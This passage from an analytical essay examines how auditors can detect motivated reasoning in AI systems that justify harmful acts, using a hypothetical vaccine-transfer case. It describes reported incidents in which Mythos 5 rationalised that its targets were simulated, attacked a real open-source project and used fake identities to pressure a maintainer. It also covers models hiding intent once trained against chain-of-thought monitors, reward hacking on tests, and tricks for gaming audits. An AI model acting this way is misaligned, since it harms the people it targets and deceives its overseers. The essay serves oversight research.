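Anthropic could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training, but it regrets its choice between two versions of the model. One had been trained with early exercises that rewarded it for accepting that some tasks were impossible. Anthropic released the other, partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with a larger set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

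Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6 on a similar test. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercises, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, so more capable models don't necessarily reason with more bias. The newer models took harmful actions only after concluding, correctly in these tests, that the environment was fake.

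### The October reports on Mythos 5

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, saw similar behaviour in its own cybersecurity tests in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, this time giving them internet access on purpose. In 10 of the runs, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

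When AISI published that report in August, it could not say when the model understood that it was acting in the real world. AISI published its alignment findings on 23 October and summarised them in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day.

AISI recreated the situation in simulations. The Indian Express reports that AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that the model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. AISI, which didn't build the model, thus found the same gap between words and actions that Anthropic had found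 in September.

AISI also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express, this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. In Anthropic's September experiment, a blunt enough statement did stop the original plan. The incidents and prompts differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but an auditor shouldn't expect one clear sentence to stop every motivated system.

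Mythos 5 repeatedly gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated, but never gave one that they were real. If it had only been confused, it should sometimes have made the opposite mistake.

Mythos 5 may be unusually bad in this respect. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in Anthropic's October analysis, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But AISI found similar problems in models from other companies, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI's experiments covered only cybersecurity, so nobody knows how common these problems are outside it. Motivated reasoning can also mislead developers' automated monitors.

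### From "this is a simulation" to "this saves more lives"

These investigations are the best evidence so far that capable AI systems fit their premises to a conclusion, but they are not evidence of the whole pattern in the vaccine case. "This is a simulation" is a factual claim that anyone with access to the network could test. The investigators knew it was false in the original incidents, so they could mark each of the model's interpretations right or wrong. Nobody knows the true outbreak risk in B, so claims about it can't be marked the same way.

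The claims also differ in whether they deny the harm. If the internet had been a simulation, there would have been no victims, so Mythos 5 was denying the harm. The vaccine system admits the 12 deaths but argues that something outweighs them. The closest example to that argument is the racist essay, which comes from a small model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

The rerun test should still work on a greater-good claim if the auditor is careful about which evidence to edit. Suppose the auditor restores the system to the day before the transfer and gives it an archive in which no district like B ever had an outbreak. An honest system would still send the doses, because by its own formula the transfer comes out 36 lives ahead even with p at zero. The auditor therefore has to remove the evidence for future trust as well, which brings the total to −9. If the system still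 sends the doses and offers some new benefit as the reason, the original premises probably weren't why it sent them the first time.

The auditor would need the same model version, instructions and records as on the day, and enough reruns to average out chance. The test looks at what the system does, so it could still work on a system whose developer had trained it to write more convincing reasons. It can't be used on a welfare weight in the same way, because no evidence supports the weight in the first place. The auditor could instead swap the names of the two districts in the files, and see whether the 1.5 stays with the people it supposedly describes or moves to wherever the system wants to send the doses. (Inconsistent weights in earlier decisions are a similar sign.)

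### How people do it

People have been fitting numbers to conclusions for much longer, and some of the research on them suggests further signs to look for.

Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Costs were higher than forecast in almost nine out of ten projects, by 28% on average. Honest mistakes should include overestimates as well as underestimates, so the researchers concluded that planners were misrepresenting costs to get projects approved. This is the same argument as the one about Mythos 5's one-sided errors.

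Honest forecasts can also produce one-sided errors. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau pointed out in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that governments tend to build the projects that look best on paper, which will include many with accidentally underestimated costs. Even if forecasts are unbiased overall, those for the projects that get built will look too optimistic.

The vaccine system has the same problem, because it carries out the transfers with the highest estimated benefit. An auditor who checks only those will find that it exaggerates the benefits, even if it's honest, so the auditor also has to sample forecasts for transfers it considered and rejected. The auditor can also check more specifically whether the direction of the system's errors depends on its plans. For example, it might overestimate the risk in districts that would receive doses and underestimate it in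 districts that would lose them.

Another sign, drawn from research on lying, is an account with plenty of detail but little that can be checked. Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher proposed in 2014 that liars want to give plenty of detail because it is convincing, but avoid details that an investigator could check. A 2021 meta-analysis by Bruno Verschuere and colleagues supported this. Truth-tellers gave more checkable details on average, but the difference was moderate and the two groups overlapped a lot. The sign is probably weaker still for forecasts, because an honest forecaster may have nothing checkable to offer about an outbreak that never happened, whereas a truthful suspect can usually name a witness or a shop with a camera.

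The method works better when interviewers tell people in advance that they will check the details, because truth-tellers then give more details and liars mostly can't. An agency could do the same by telling its system, before any transfer, which records an auditor will want to see.

In *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability* (2015), Justin Friesen, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay studied how people respond when facts contradict their views. In one experiment, 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings for or against their position. When the findings went against them, people on both sides were more likely to say that the issue was a matter of moral opinion rather than fact. The result comes from a small set of experiments by one team, so it deserves less confidence than the pattern in construction costs.

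If AI systems behave similarly, the order in which they give reasons will matter. An early draft of the vaccine justification might cite only the outbreak risk. If the welfare weight and the fifty-year forecast appear only after someone points out that just 3 of the 100 comparable districts had outbreaks, the system has moved to claims that are harder to test. An honest system might also add arguments after a challenge, but it should lower p at the same time.

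### Combining the signs

None of these signs is conclusive alone, but an auditor can combine them using Bayes' rule if they can estimate how often each sign appears in motivated justifications and in honest ones. Nobody has measured these rates for harm justifications, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose that 10% of the justifications an auditor sees are motivated. Suppose also that the structure of the vaccine argument, with true but uninformative premises around uncheckable ones that decide the verdict, appears in 90% of motivated justifications and 40% of honest ones. The honest rate is high because an honest health officer who prevents an outbreak has to argue this way too. Then:

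odds after = (10 / 90) × (90% / 40%) = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 correspond to a 20% probability that the reasoning is motivated. Out of 1,000 justifications, 90 motivated ones and 360 honest ones would have this structure, so four out of five with the structure would be honest. An auditor who treated the structure as proof of bad faith would usually be wrong.

Now add a sign that is eight times as likely under motivated reasoning. Say that a system keeps to its plan after the auditor has removed all the support for it in 80% of motivated cases and 10% of honest ones. The calculation becomes:

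odds after = 0.25 × (80% / 10%) = 2

The probability is now 67%. If the system changes its plan instead, the odds are 0.25 × (20% / 90%), and the probability drops to about 5%. So the rerun is worth doing even if the auditor expects it to clear the system.

The result depends heavily on the starting rate:

| Share of justifications that are motivated | After seeing the structure | After both signs |
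|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 27% |
| 10% | 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 49% | 89% |

Anthropic found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of its recent models' training episodes, which is the closest thing we have to a measured rate of motivated reasoning. But those were cases such as breaking an instruction because the tests wouldn't check it, so the rate may not help much in predicting how often a system that has caused deaths will argue in bad faith. Researchers could get better numbers by using the training studies' method, giving some systems a motive and others none, and then having both write justifications for the same harmful act.

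Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't make the other more likely among motivated systems or among honest ones. A lack of checkable details is nearly the same observation as the argument's structure, so an auditor who counted both at full strength would be using one piece of evidence twice. If the second sign multiplied the odds by only 1.2, for example, the probability would rise from 20% to 23%. The dates on the planning files are more independent, and so is the rerun, which tests the system's behaviour rather than the text of its argument.

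Of the 108 systems in the group of 1,000 that show both signs, 72 (67%) are motivated and 36 are honest. The auditor still has to work out whether the harm was justified in all 108 cases, because a system with a bad motive can be right about the risk.

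## Ruling on the case and setting penalties

The auditor must judge the argument, the act and the system separately, because a system's motive doesn't determine whether its act was right.

### What a penalty can apply to

- The argument can lose credit. The auditor gives its unsupported claims less weight, in this case and in later ones that reuse them.
- The agency can refuse the act, reverse it, or require a person's permission before the system does anything similar.
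- The system can lose authority. The agency can narrow its discretion, have it retrained, or withdraw it.

Suppose 15 of the 100 untreated districts had suffered outbreaks instead of 3, but reruns showed that the system would have sent the doses whatever its files contained. At a 15% risk, the transfer saves a net 20 lives, even with equal weights and no credit for future trust. The agency should leave the doses in B and stop letting this system decide. If an honest system had instead taken its 10% figure from an archive full of duplicate records, the agency should correct the archive and would have little reason to retrain the system.

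Penalties on the system should also be limited to the work it did badly. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that an AI system should be authorised for one particular use, because skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at the next. In a field experiment they cite, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one harder task consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the correct answer. The vaccine system might therefore lose the power to move doses between districts but still be allowed to order syringes.

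Konrad and colleagues list six things a deployment needs: a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a named person who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. They would withhold authorisation if any one were missing. A simple average would give a system with five of the six a score of 83%, even if it lacked the procedure for withdrawing permission.

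Companies sometimes withhold a system. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive about its own actions than the previous model and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That seems right for vaccines too, because if a depot manager blocks a forbidden transfer, the agency has learned nearly as much about the system as if the doses had left.

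### Justified, unjustified or undetermined

The auditor needs a third verdict because the evidence often fits both of the others. A workable definition uses the range of net benefits that the evidence supports:

- justified, if the whole range is above zero
- unjustified, if the whole range is below zero
- undetermined, if the range includes zero

With equal weights and no credit for future trust, the data from 100 untreated district-years give a net benefit between −8.8 and +7.0 lives. Because that range includes both net harm and net benefit, the verdict on the transfer is "undetermined". If 500 district-years had shown the same 3% rate, the top of the range would have been about −0.2 lives, and the verdict under the same assumptions would have been "unjustified".

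A third verdict, such as "undetermined", is useful only if its consequences differ from those of the other two. For centuries, Scottish juries could choose between guilty, not guilty and not proven. "Not proven" freed the accused just as "not guilty" did, and no statute explained the difference. The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict in 2025. An agency should decide in advance what follows from an "undetermined" ruling. It could let a past act stand but require permission for the next one, and set a date for reopening the case.

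### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and here it should be split. Whoever accuses the system has to show that it caused harm, which in the vaccine case means defending the comparison behind the 12 deaths. The system then has to support the benefits that it says outweigh the harm, since it could have asked somebody about them before acting.

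Safety cases already work roughly this way, since a plant operator can't just point out that nobody has proved the plant dangerous. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) considers what safety cases should look like for frontier AI systems.

However, the system can reasonably be expected to produce only evidence it had or could have collected. Nobody can show what would have happened in district B without the doses. If the system could have kept records but didn't, that should count against it. If no records could have existed, its claim still gets little credit, but the system has done nothing wrong by lacking them.

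How much proof to require depends on the cost of each mistake. Approval has the higher expected value when the probability that the act is beneficial exceeds:

required probability = loss if wrongly approved / (loss if wrongly approved + gain lost if wrongly refused)

Approving the proposed transfer loses 8.8 lives if B's outbreak risk is 0.6%, the low end of the measured range, and gains 7.0 if it is 8.5%, the high end.

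| Situation | Loss if wrongly approved | Gain lost if wrongly refused | Required probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision is final | 8.8 | 7.0 | 56% |
| The agency could take doses back in time to halve the loss | 4.4 | 7.0 | 39% |
| A month's delay would settle the question | 8.8 | 0.6 | 94% |

Reversibility lowers the bar because a mistake that can be undone does less harm. Urgency lowers it because waiting loses more of the benefit. When there is time to wait, refusing loses only about a twelfth of the year's benefit, so the system should need very strong evidence to go ahead at once. In a real emergency, waiting loses the whole benefit, and the bar drops from 94% to 56%.

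A claim of urgency is also a premise, and it can usually be checked. If the system spent nine days planning the transfer and a duty officer could have answered within an hour, the emergency doesn't excuse its failure to ask. Urgency is a reason to let the doses go and hold the full review afterwards, but it doesn't make a forecast more accurate, and the burden of proof stays on the system.

### How much credit to give claims that nobody can check

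An agency that handles many cases will want a fixed rule. The simplest rule counts only the premises that can be checked, which gives −10 for the vaccine transfer.

That seems harsh, because the system's other claims might be partly right. The system's total is 66 lives and the auditor's is −10, a difference of 76. A natural compromise is to credit 10% of that difference. The result is −10 + 7.6 = −2.4, so the agency still rejects the transfer.

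But suppose the system claims 300 future lives instead of 30. Its total becomes 1.5 × (2 + 20 + 300) − 12 = 471, which is 481 above the auditor's figure. The same rule gives −10 + 48.1 = +38.1, so the agency approves, although nothing has changed in either district. A claim of 46 would have been enough to break even. Cutting the credit to 1% only raises that number to 646, which is just as easy to write, so a proportional discount still rewards exaggeration.

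A cap avoids this. Suppose the agency credits uncheckable benefits only up to the size of the checkable ones. The checkable benefit is the 2 fewer routine deaths in B, so the system gets at most 2 more:

| Rule | Result if F = 30 | Result if F = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Count only checkable premises | −10 | −10 |
| Credit 10% of the uncheckable gain | −2.4 | +38.1 |
| Cap uncheckable benefits at the checkable benefit | −8 | −8 |

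Under the cap, the system gains nothing by raising F. It can gain by finding more benefits that somebody can check.

The cap will make the agency refuse some transfers that would have saved lives. If B's risk really was 10%, the transfer was worth 10 lives, with equal weights and future trust left out. The agency would still have to refuse it, and ten such refusals would lose 100 lives on average. To make up for 12 deaths, a transfer needs a checkable benefit of at least 6 lives, which is rarely possible to show for prevention.

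The answer also depends on what the auditor counts as checkable. If the auditor accepts that B resembled the untreated districts, their 3% rate is worth 6 lives in B. The checkable benefit is then 8, the cap allows 8 more, and the transfer passes by 4 lives. At the bottom of the measured range, 0.6%, the checkable benefit is only 3.2, and the transfer fails by 5.6. The low figure is better if the burden of proof is on the system. The one-to-one ratio is also arbitrary. The agency should fix both the ratio and what counts as checkable before it sees a case. Otherwise, the auditor can choose them to get either answer.

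### Why a bigger claim shouldn't earn more credit

Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to verify "cheap talk". Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such messages can convey when the sender and receiver want somewhat different things.

Suppose the agency thinks B's outbreak risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20%. The system knows the true figure but always tries to get the agency to act as if it were 2 percentage points higher. If the agency believed exact numbers, the system would add 2 to each. The agency would learn to subtract 2, the system would add more, and exact numbers would stop being credible. The most informative reports that stay credible say only whether the risk is below or above 6%, which the agency takes to mean 3% or 13% on average. When the true risk is exactly 6%, the system's target is 8%, which is equally far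 from 3% and 13%, so it has no reason to misreport.

If the bias reaches 5 points, the messages convey no information. So when an auditor reads "10%" from a system biased toward sending the doses, the figure can mean at most something like "fairly high". Writing 300 instead of 30 adds no information if the system would have written 300 anyway.

Under the theory, a system's forecasts could be worth taking at face value if it shares the agency's aims. But the auditor has to establish from the system's record that it shares them, because a biased system would also say that it does.

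### What silence tells the auditor

Evidence is much more useful when a system can hide it but can't fake it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under the right conditions, a sceptical audience can get whoever holds such evidence to disclose all of it.

Suppose a survey has measured how much trust rose in B, somewhere between 0 and 10 points, and the system can choose whether to publish the result. If no system published, the auditor would guess the average, 5 points. Any system with a rise above 5 would then do better by publishing. The systems still withholding their results would have rises between 0 and 5, averaging 2.5, so those above 2.5 would publish too. This continues until the auditor can treat a withheld result as a rise of zero.

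Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that the argument fails if the auditor isn't sure the evidence exists. Suppose half of all systems have no survey. The auditor then can't distinguish these from systems that withhold a rise below about 4.1 points, and the auditor's best estimate after silence is also about 4.1, not 0. The argument also fails if publishing is expensive or if the audience is too trusting. In laboratory experiments by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, people were not suspicious enough about why they had received no information.

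An agency can fix some of this by knowing what records exist. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommended in September 2026 that developers keep agents' transcripts in tamper-proof storage, such as accounts that allow data to be written only once. If the agency holds an index of these files, anyone who falsely claims to have no record risks being caught. But no disclosure rule helps with the missing district B, because there is nothing to disclose.

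### Which claims to check

An auditor who has time to check only some of the claims has to choose which ones to check. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied this choice in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004). In their model, a listener can verify only one of two facts before accepting or rejecting a speaker's request.

Suppose the transfer is justified only if the doses reached enough people in B and no spare doses were available elsewhere. A system that meets only one condition can still claim to meet both. If the auditor always checks coverage, a system that ignored spare doses at the depot will pass, and if the auditor always checks the depot, a system with poor coverage will pass. Choosing the check at random doesn't remove the problem, because the chances of a wrong ruling in the honest case and the two dishonest ones must still add up to at least 1.

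The auditor can choose which kind of case to get wrong, though. Suppose past cases suggest that both claims are true 60% of the time, only the coverage claim is false 30% of the time, and only the depot claim is false 10% of the time. Always checking the coverage claim leads to a wrong ruling in 10% of cases, choosing by coin toss in 20%, and always checking the depot claim in 30%. So the auditor should check the claim that is most often false, provided that finding it false would change the verdict. The system should have to state all its claims before it learns which one the auditor will check.

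### How investors price unobservable values

Investors face the same problem as auditors with Level 3 assets, which a company values using its own unobservable inputs. In *FAS 157 and the Impact of Corporate Governance Mechanisms*, Song, Thomas and Yi (2010) studied how the stock market priced American banks' assets in the first three quarters of 2008. Investors valued assets with observable prices at close to the stated figure. They valued a dollar of Level 3 assets at about 68 cents, according to Goh, Li and colleagues (2015) in *Market pricing of banks’ fair value assets reported under SFAS 157*.

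Banks varied widely around this average. Investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets at 82 cents at banks with strong corporate governance, but at only 6 cents at banks with weak governance, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Song and colleagues think strong governance reduces errors and bias in the estimates. Governance made much less difference for assets with market prices, where there is less room to invent a number.

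Later research suggests that the discount is smaller and less permanent. Goh and colleagues found that investors valued a dollar of Level 3 assets at 79 cents in 2008 and 88 cents in 2011. By 2011 the gap with the other levels was no longer statistically significant. Investors didn't apply a bigger discount to banks that had reported larger gains on these assets, which suggests that they worried more about honest error than about manipulation. *Who's the fairest of them all?* (Lawrence, Siriviriyakul and Sloan, 2016) studied closed-end funds, which report fair values for nearly all their assets, and found Level 3 values about as informative to investors as the others. It attributes the earlier results to missing data about banks' other assets. *Convergence in Motion* (Filip, Hammami and colleagues, 2021), a review of the whole literature, still finds that Level 3 values are less informative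 overall, though the gap has narrowed over time.

The most useful finding for an agency is that estimates seem to earn more trust when they come with information about their reliability. *Voluntary Fair Value Disclosures Beyond SFAS 157's Three-Level Estimates* found that investors paid more for Level 3 assets when companies volunteered such information, especially about independent pricing. Similarly, an auditor could give more weight to an outbreak estimate from an outside epidemiologist than to the system's own.

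Investors apply a proportional discount, but that is weak support for using one here, because a bank that triples the stated value of a loan has auditors to satisfy, may face a lawsuit, and will eventually have to sell the loan or collect on it. No sale or collection will ever test the claim about the outbreak that didn't happen in B. Until an agency has comparable controls, its system resembles a bank with weak governance, and 6 cents on the dollar is a fairer guide than 82.

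### Scoring forecasts that come true or don't

A better approach than discounting exaggeration is to make it costly. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability it actually believes. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a well-known one in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when f equals q.

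The 100 untreated district-years had 3 outbreaks, so the system's forecasts of 10% score:

3 × (0.1 − 1)² + 97 × (0.1 − 0)² = 2.43 + 0.97 = 3.40

Forecasts of 3% would have scored 2.91. Exaggerating worsened the system's score by only 0.49 points over 100 forecasts, which won't deter it if it gains a lot from each approved transfer. The agency has to tie a larger consequence to the score, such as how many doses the system may move without asking. With only 3 outbreaks, the score is also noisy, so the agency shouldn't base much on it until many forecasts have resolved.

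This method can't score the forecast for B, because B got the doses. A system could therefore give honest ratings to the districts it plans to leave alone and inflated ratings to those it proposes to treat. Yiling Chen and Ian Kash showed in 2011 that a forecaster advising on a decision has a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the agency randomly leaves one in ten of the proposed districts untreated, it can score the forecasts for those districts and multiply the scores by ten. Any inflated rating could then count against the system. However, some districts would go without doses that the agency might otherwise have sent.

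### Scoring claims that never resolve

Economists have tried scoring people's reports against each other for claims that nobody will ever settle. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the auditor rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report.

Suppose two forecasters study B separately. Its risk is equally likely to be high or low, and each study gets the right answer 80% of the time. A forecaster who finds "high" should expect the other to find "high" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If a forecaster reports "high", the auditor enters a 68% forecast that the other will also report "high", then calculates its Brier score using the other's report. If a forecaster reports "low", the auditor enters 32% instead. When the other forecaster is honest, a forecaster who found "high" averages 0.22 by reporting it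 honestly and a worse score of 0.35 by lying.

That condition is a serious weakness. If both forecasters ignore B and always answer "high", they each score (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10, which is better than they would score by answering honestly. The auditor must also know the starting probabilities and the accuracy of the studies, and the two studies must not share errors. Two copies of the same AI model would fail badly on that last requirement.

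Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, doesn't require the auditor to know the probabilities. It asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share giving it / predicted share)

The predicted share is a geometric average, and accurate predictions earn a separate reward. Suppose 30% of a panel of epidemiologists answer that B's risk was above 5%, and everyone had predicted 20%. That answer scores ln(0.3 / 0.2) = 0.41, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13. This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so the group as a whole underestimates how many people hold it.

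The proof assumes a large panel whose members start from the same beliefs, treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think, and expect the others to be honest. Some evidence suggests that the method works on people. When Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about research misconduct in 2012, 1.7% of those scored this way admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the rest.

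Both methods reward honest opinions, which can still be wrong. If every epidemiologist on the panel has read the same misleading report, they can all honestly overestimate the risk. The truth serum can also help find out whether residents really think a welfare weight of 1.5 is fair, but it can't show that the weight is fair.

### Provisional approval

When the verdict is undetermined and some evidence will arrive later, the agency can approve an act for a limited time on the strength of dated predictions. For the next transfer to a district like B, the system might send 2,500 doses instead of 10,000 and commit to these:

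| Date | Prediction | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | Clinic records show that the doses reached at least 70% of the target group | No more doses go out |
| 12 months | Routine vaccinations rise by at least 5 points more than in similar districts | F counts as zero in later cases |
| After 100 untreated district-years rated at 10% | At least 5 outbreaks occur | Transfers based on this rating need permission |

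The middle row uses an early sign of the long-term benefit. The last row shows why thresholds need thought. If the true risk is 10%, an honest system would fall short of 5 outbreaks about 2% of the time. If the true risk is 3%, an overconfident system would reach 5 by chance about 18% of the time. A higher threshold would catch more bad ratings but also fail more good ones.

Somebody independent should measure the result of each prediction, and the approval should lapse automatically if a prediction fails or the data never arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration provisionally approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a follow-up trial failed to show a benefit, but the approval lasted until 2023. Medical AI may be approved with no follow-up planned. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the documents for approved devices contained a forward-looking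 study of how the device performed after release.

AI developers have begun to use stages as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An agency could also expand a system's discretion in stages, letting it move more doses without permission as its predictions come true.

Provisional approval doesn't suit large, irreversible harms, because by the time a prediction fails, people have already died. The agency can't reverse the 12 deaths from the original transfer, but it can record the verdict as undetermined, treat the system's 10% ratings as roughly 3% until it has better data, and require permission for any further transfer that the system predicts will cause deaths.

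### Why training needs separate rules

After a ruling against the system, the developer could train it by penalising any motivated reasoning in the log until that reasoning disappears. The risk is that the model keeps the behaviour and stops writing down the reasons.

Coding tasks provide direct evidence for this, since models sometimes cheat on them by exploiting the tests instead of solving the problem. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, used GPT-4o to monitor one of the company's most advanced models at the time. The monitor was much better at catching cheating when it read the model's reasoning than when it read only the model's actions and outputs. But as Khursheed and colleagues summarise the finding, training the model against the monitor taught it to hide its intent. The developer's log then shows fewer signs of cheating but is less useful for detecting it.

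Models can also become harder to monitor when nobody grades their reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating, and left the reasoning out of the reward. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned rules against cheating learned to cheat too, and monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating.

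The main laboratories now generally try to keep reasoning out of the reward. In the guidelines it published on 29 September 2026, OpenAI said that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, The Indian Express reports. This is a recommended practice, and companies have broken it by accident:

- OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning of several earlier models, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the models, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis.
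- Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

These accidents are mildly reassuring about small amounts of pressure on the reasoning. They don't show that a deliberate penalty would be safe, and OpenAI still expects that enough pressure would make the reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning on other rewards seems less damaging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which predates its current models, found that training at the scale used then didn't meaningfully reduce how much monitors could learn from a model's reasoning, and that asking follow-up questions helped them learn more.

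An auditor should read the reasoning log and use it in the ruling, but the developer shouldn't use the auditor's opinion of the reasoning or the written justification as a reward. Scores on resolved forecasts are a safer reward, because the system can improve them only by forecasting better, at least if it can't influence which cases resolve.

Penalising the act is also safer than penalising the explanation, but if the auditor discovered a forbidden transfer only by reading the system's reasoning, a penalty for the transfer still teaches the system that writing down its plans gets it caught. A developer can avoid some of this by using the log to find the fault in the training instead of penalising the system. If the vaccine system learned to favour campaigns because it earned a reward for completing each one, the developer can remove that reward and train a new version without grading the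 old version's stated reasons.

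## How systems could adapt, and which honest cases the rules would punish

An agency that follows the rules described so far will reward checkable benefits, written predictions and fair comparisons. A system with information about these rules, or one trained on audit results, may find easy ways to supply all three. But an honest system that prevented an outbreak may be unable to supply any of them.

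### Cheap ways to satisfy an auditor

The simplest trick is to add checkable premises for appearance. The system could attach temperature logs, delivery receipts and staff rosters to the vaccine justification, all accurate but uninformative. An auditor can recognize this trick by a long list of confirmed premises with likelihood ratios of 1, and should ignore the list's length.

A system can also include a real benefit just to get a harmful action approved. Suppose it sends rehydration salts along with the doses, and the salts save 5 lives in B, raising the checkable benefit from 2 lives to 7. If the agency credits uncheckable benefits up to the size of the checkable ones, the total is 7 + 7 − 12 = +2, and the transfer passes. But the agency could have sent the salts without taking any doses from A. The auditor should count a benefit only if it depended on the harm, which brings the total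 back to 2 + 2 − 12 = −8.

A system can also make predictions that would come true even if its claim were false. Say it predicts that clinics will use 70% of the doses. If 95% of useful campaigns and 90% of useless ones reach that figure, success multiplies the odds that the campaign is useful by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Before the results arrive, the auditor should ask an independent person how likely the prediction would be to come true if the system's claim were false. Predictions about the gap between B and similar districts are harder to exploit than predictions about B alone, because a national trend would lift all the districts.

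A system could also choose the comparison group that makes its results look best. If there are 20 defensible groups of districts, and each has an independent 5% chance of making a useless campaign look good, there is a 64% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95²⁰). An oddly specific group, such as districts with a river port and fewer than 40,000 people, is a warning sign. If nobody fixed the group in advance, the auditor can run the comparison with every defensible group and see whether the system's choice is an outlier.

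Finally, the system can split its argument into more steps than anyone can check. If one of 1,000 steps is false, an auditor who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The sign of this tactic is a long argument that fails if any step is false. The auditor can ask for a shorter argument or have another AI system look for the flaw.

### True explanations for a biased system

In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) searched for flattering comparisons to see whether they could defend a system they knew was discriminatory. They used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, which included whether each person reoffended within two years. Four systems labelled 1,235 of these people as high or low risk. One was COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts. Of the other three, one ranked people by race, one used the actual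 record of who reoffended, and one assigned labels at random.

A separate program then gave a simple statistical fact to justify each label. It might report that people with a certain charge and a certain number of earlier convictions were significantly less likely than average to reoffend. The program couldn't mention race, sex or age, and each fact had to hold in the other 4,937 records. But it could search through any number of facts and show only one.

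| System | Labels the program could defend | Agreement between justifications and other labels |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91% | 67% |
| Ranked by race | 88% | 61% |
| Perfect knowledge | 92% | 66% |
| Random | 83% | 49% |

These figures are for justifications that mention at most two features. For 68% of the people, the program could find a true and statistically significant fact in favour of either label. In those cases, the existence of a justification was no evidence that the label was right, even though every premise could be checked.

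An auditor who can see all the cases at once can take the cases that fit a justification and check how often the system chose the label it supports. The last column gives the average share. The race-based system scores 61%, but the system with perfect knowledge scores only 66%, because any simple explanation has exceptions. Zhou and Joachims found no obvious threshold that separates a malicious justification from an honest simplification.

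Writing rival explanations, as an auditor could, worked better. Allowing race as a feature, with up to three features per explanation, raised agreement from 62% to 92% for the race-based system and from 67% to 69% for COMPAS. This test needs the decisions and the case records, but not the system's own explanations. In the vaccine case, an auditor could test whether "doses go wherever a campaign is waiting to be completed" predicts past transfers better than the system's risk ratings do.

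The study was a simulation that used a fairly basic explanation method. No human auditor read the justifications, and the study assumed that people would accept any that were simple, true and relevant. A careful auditor might reject some of them, but to do so would also have to know about the search.

### Following one disputed premise

In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

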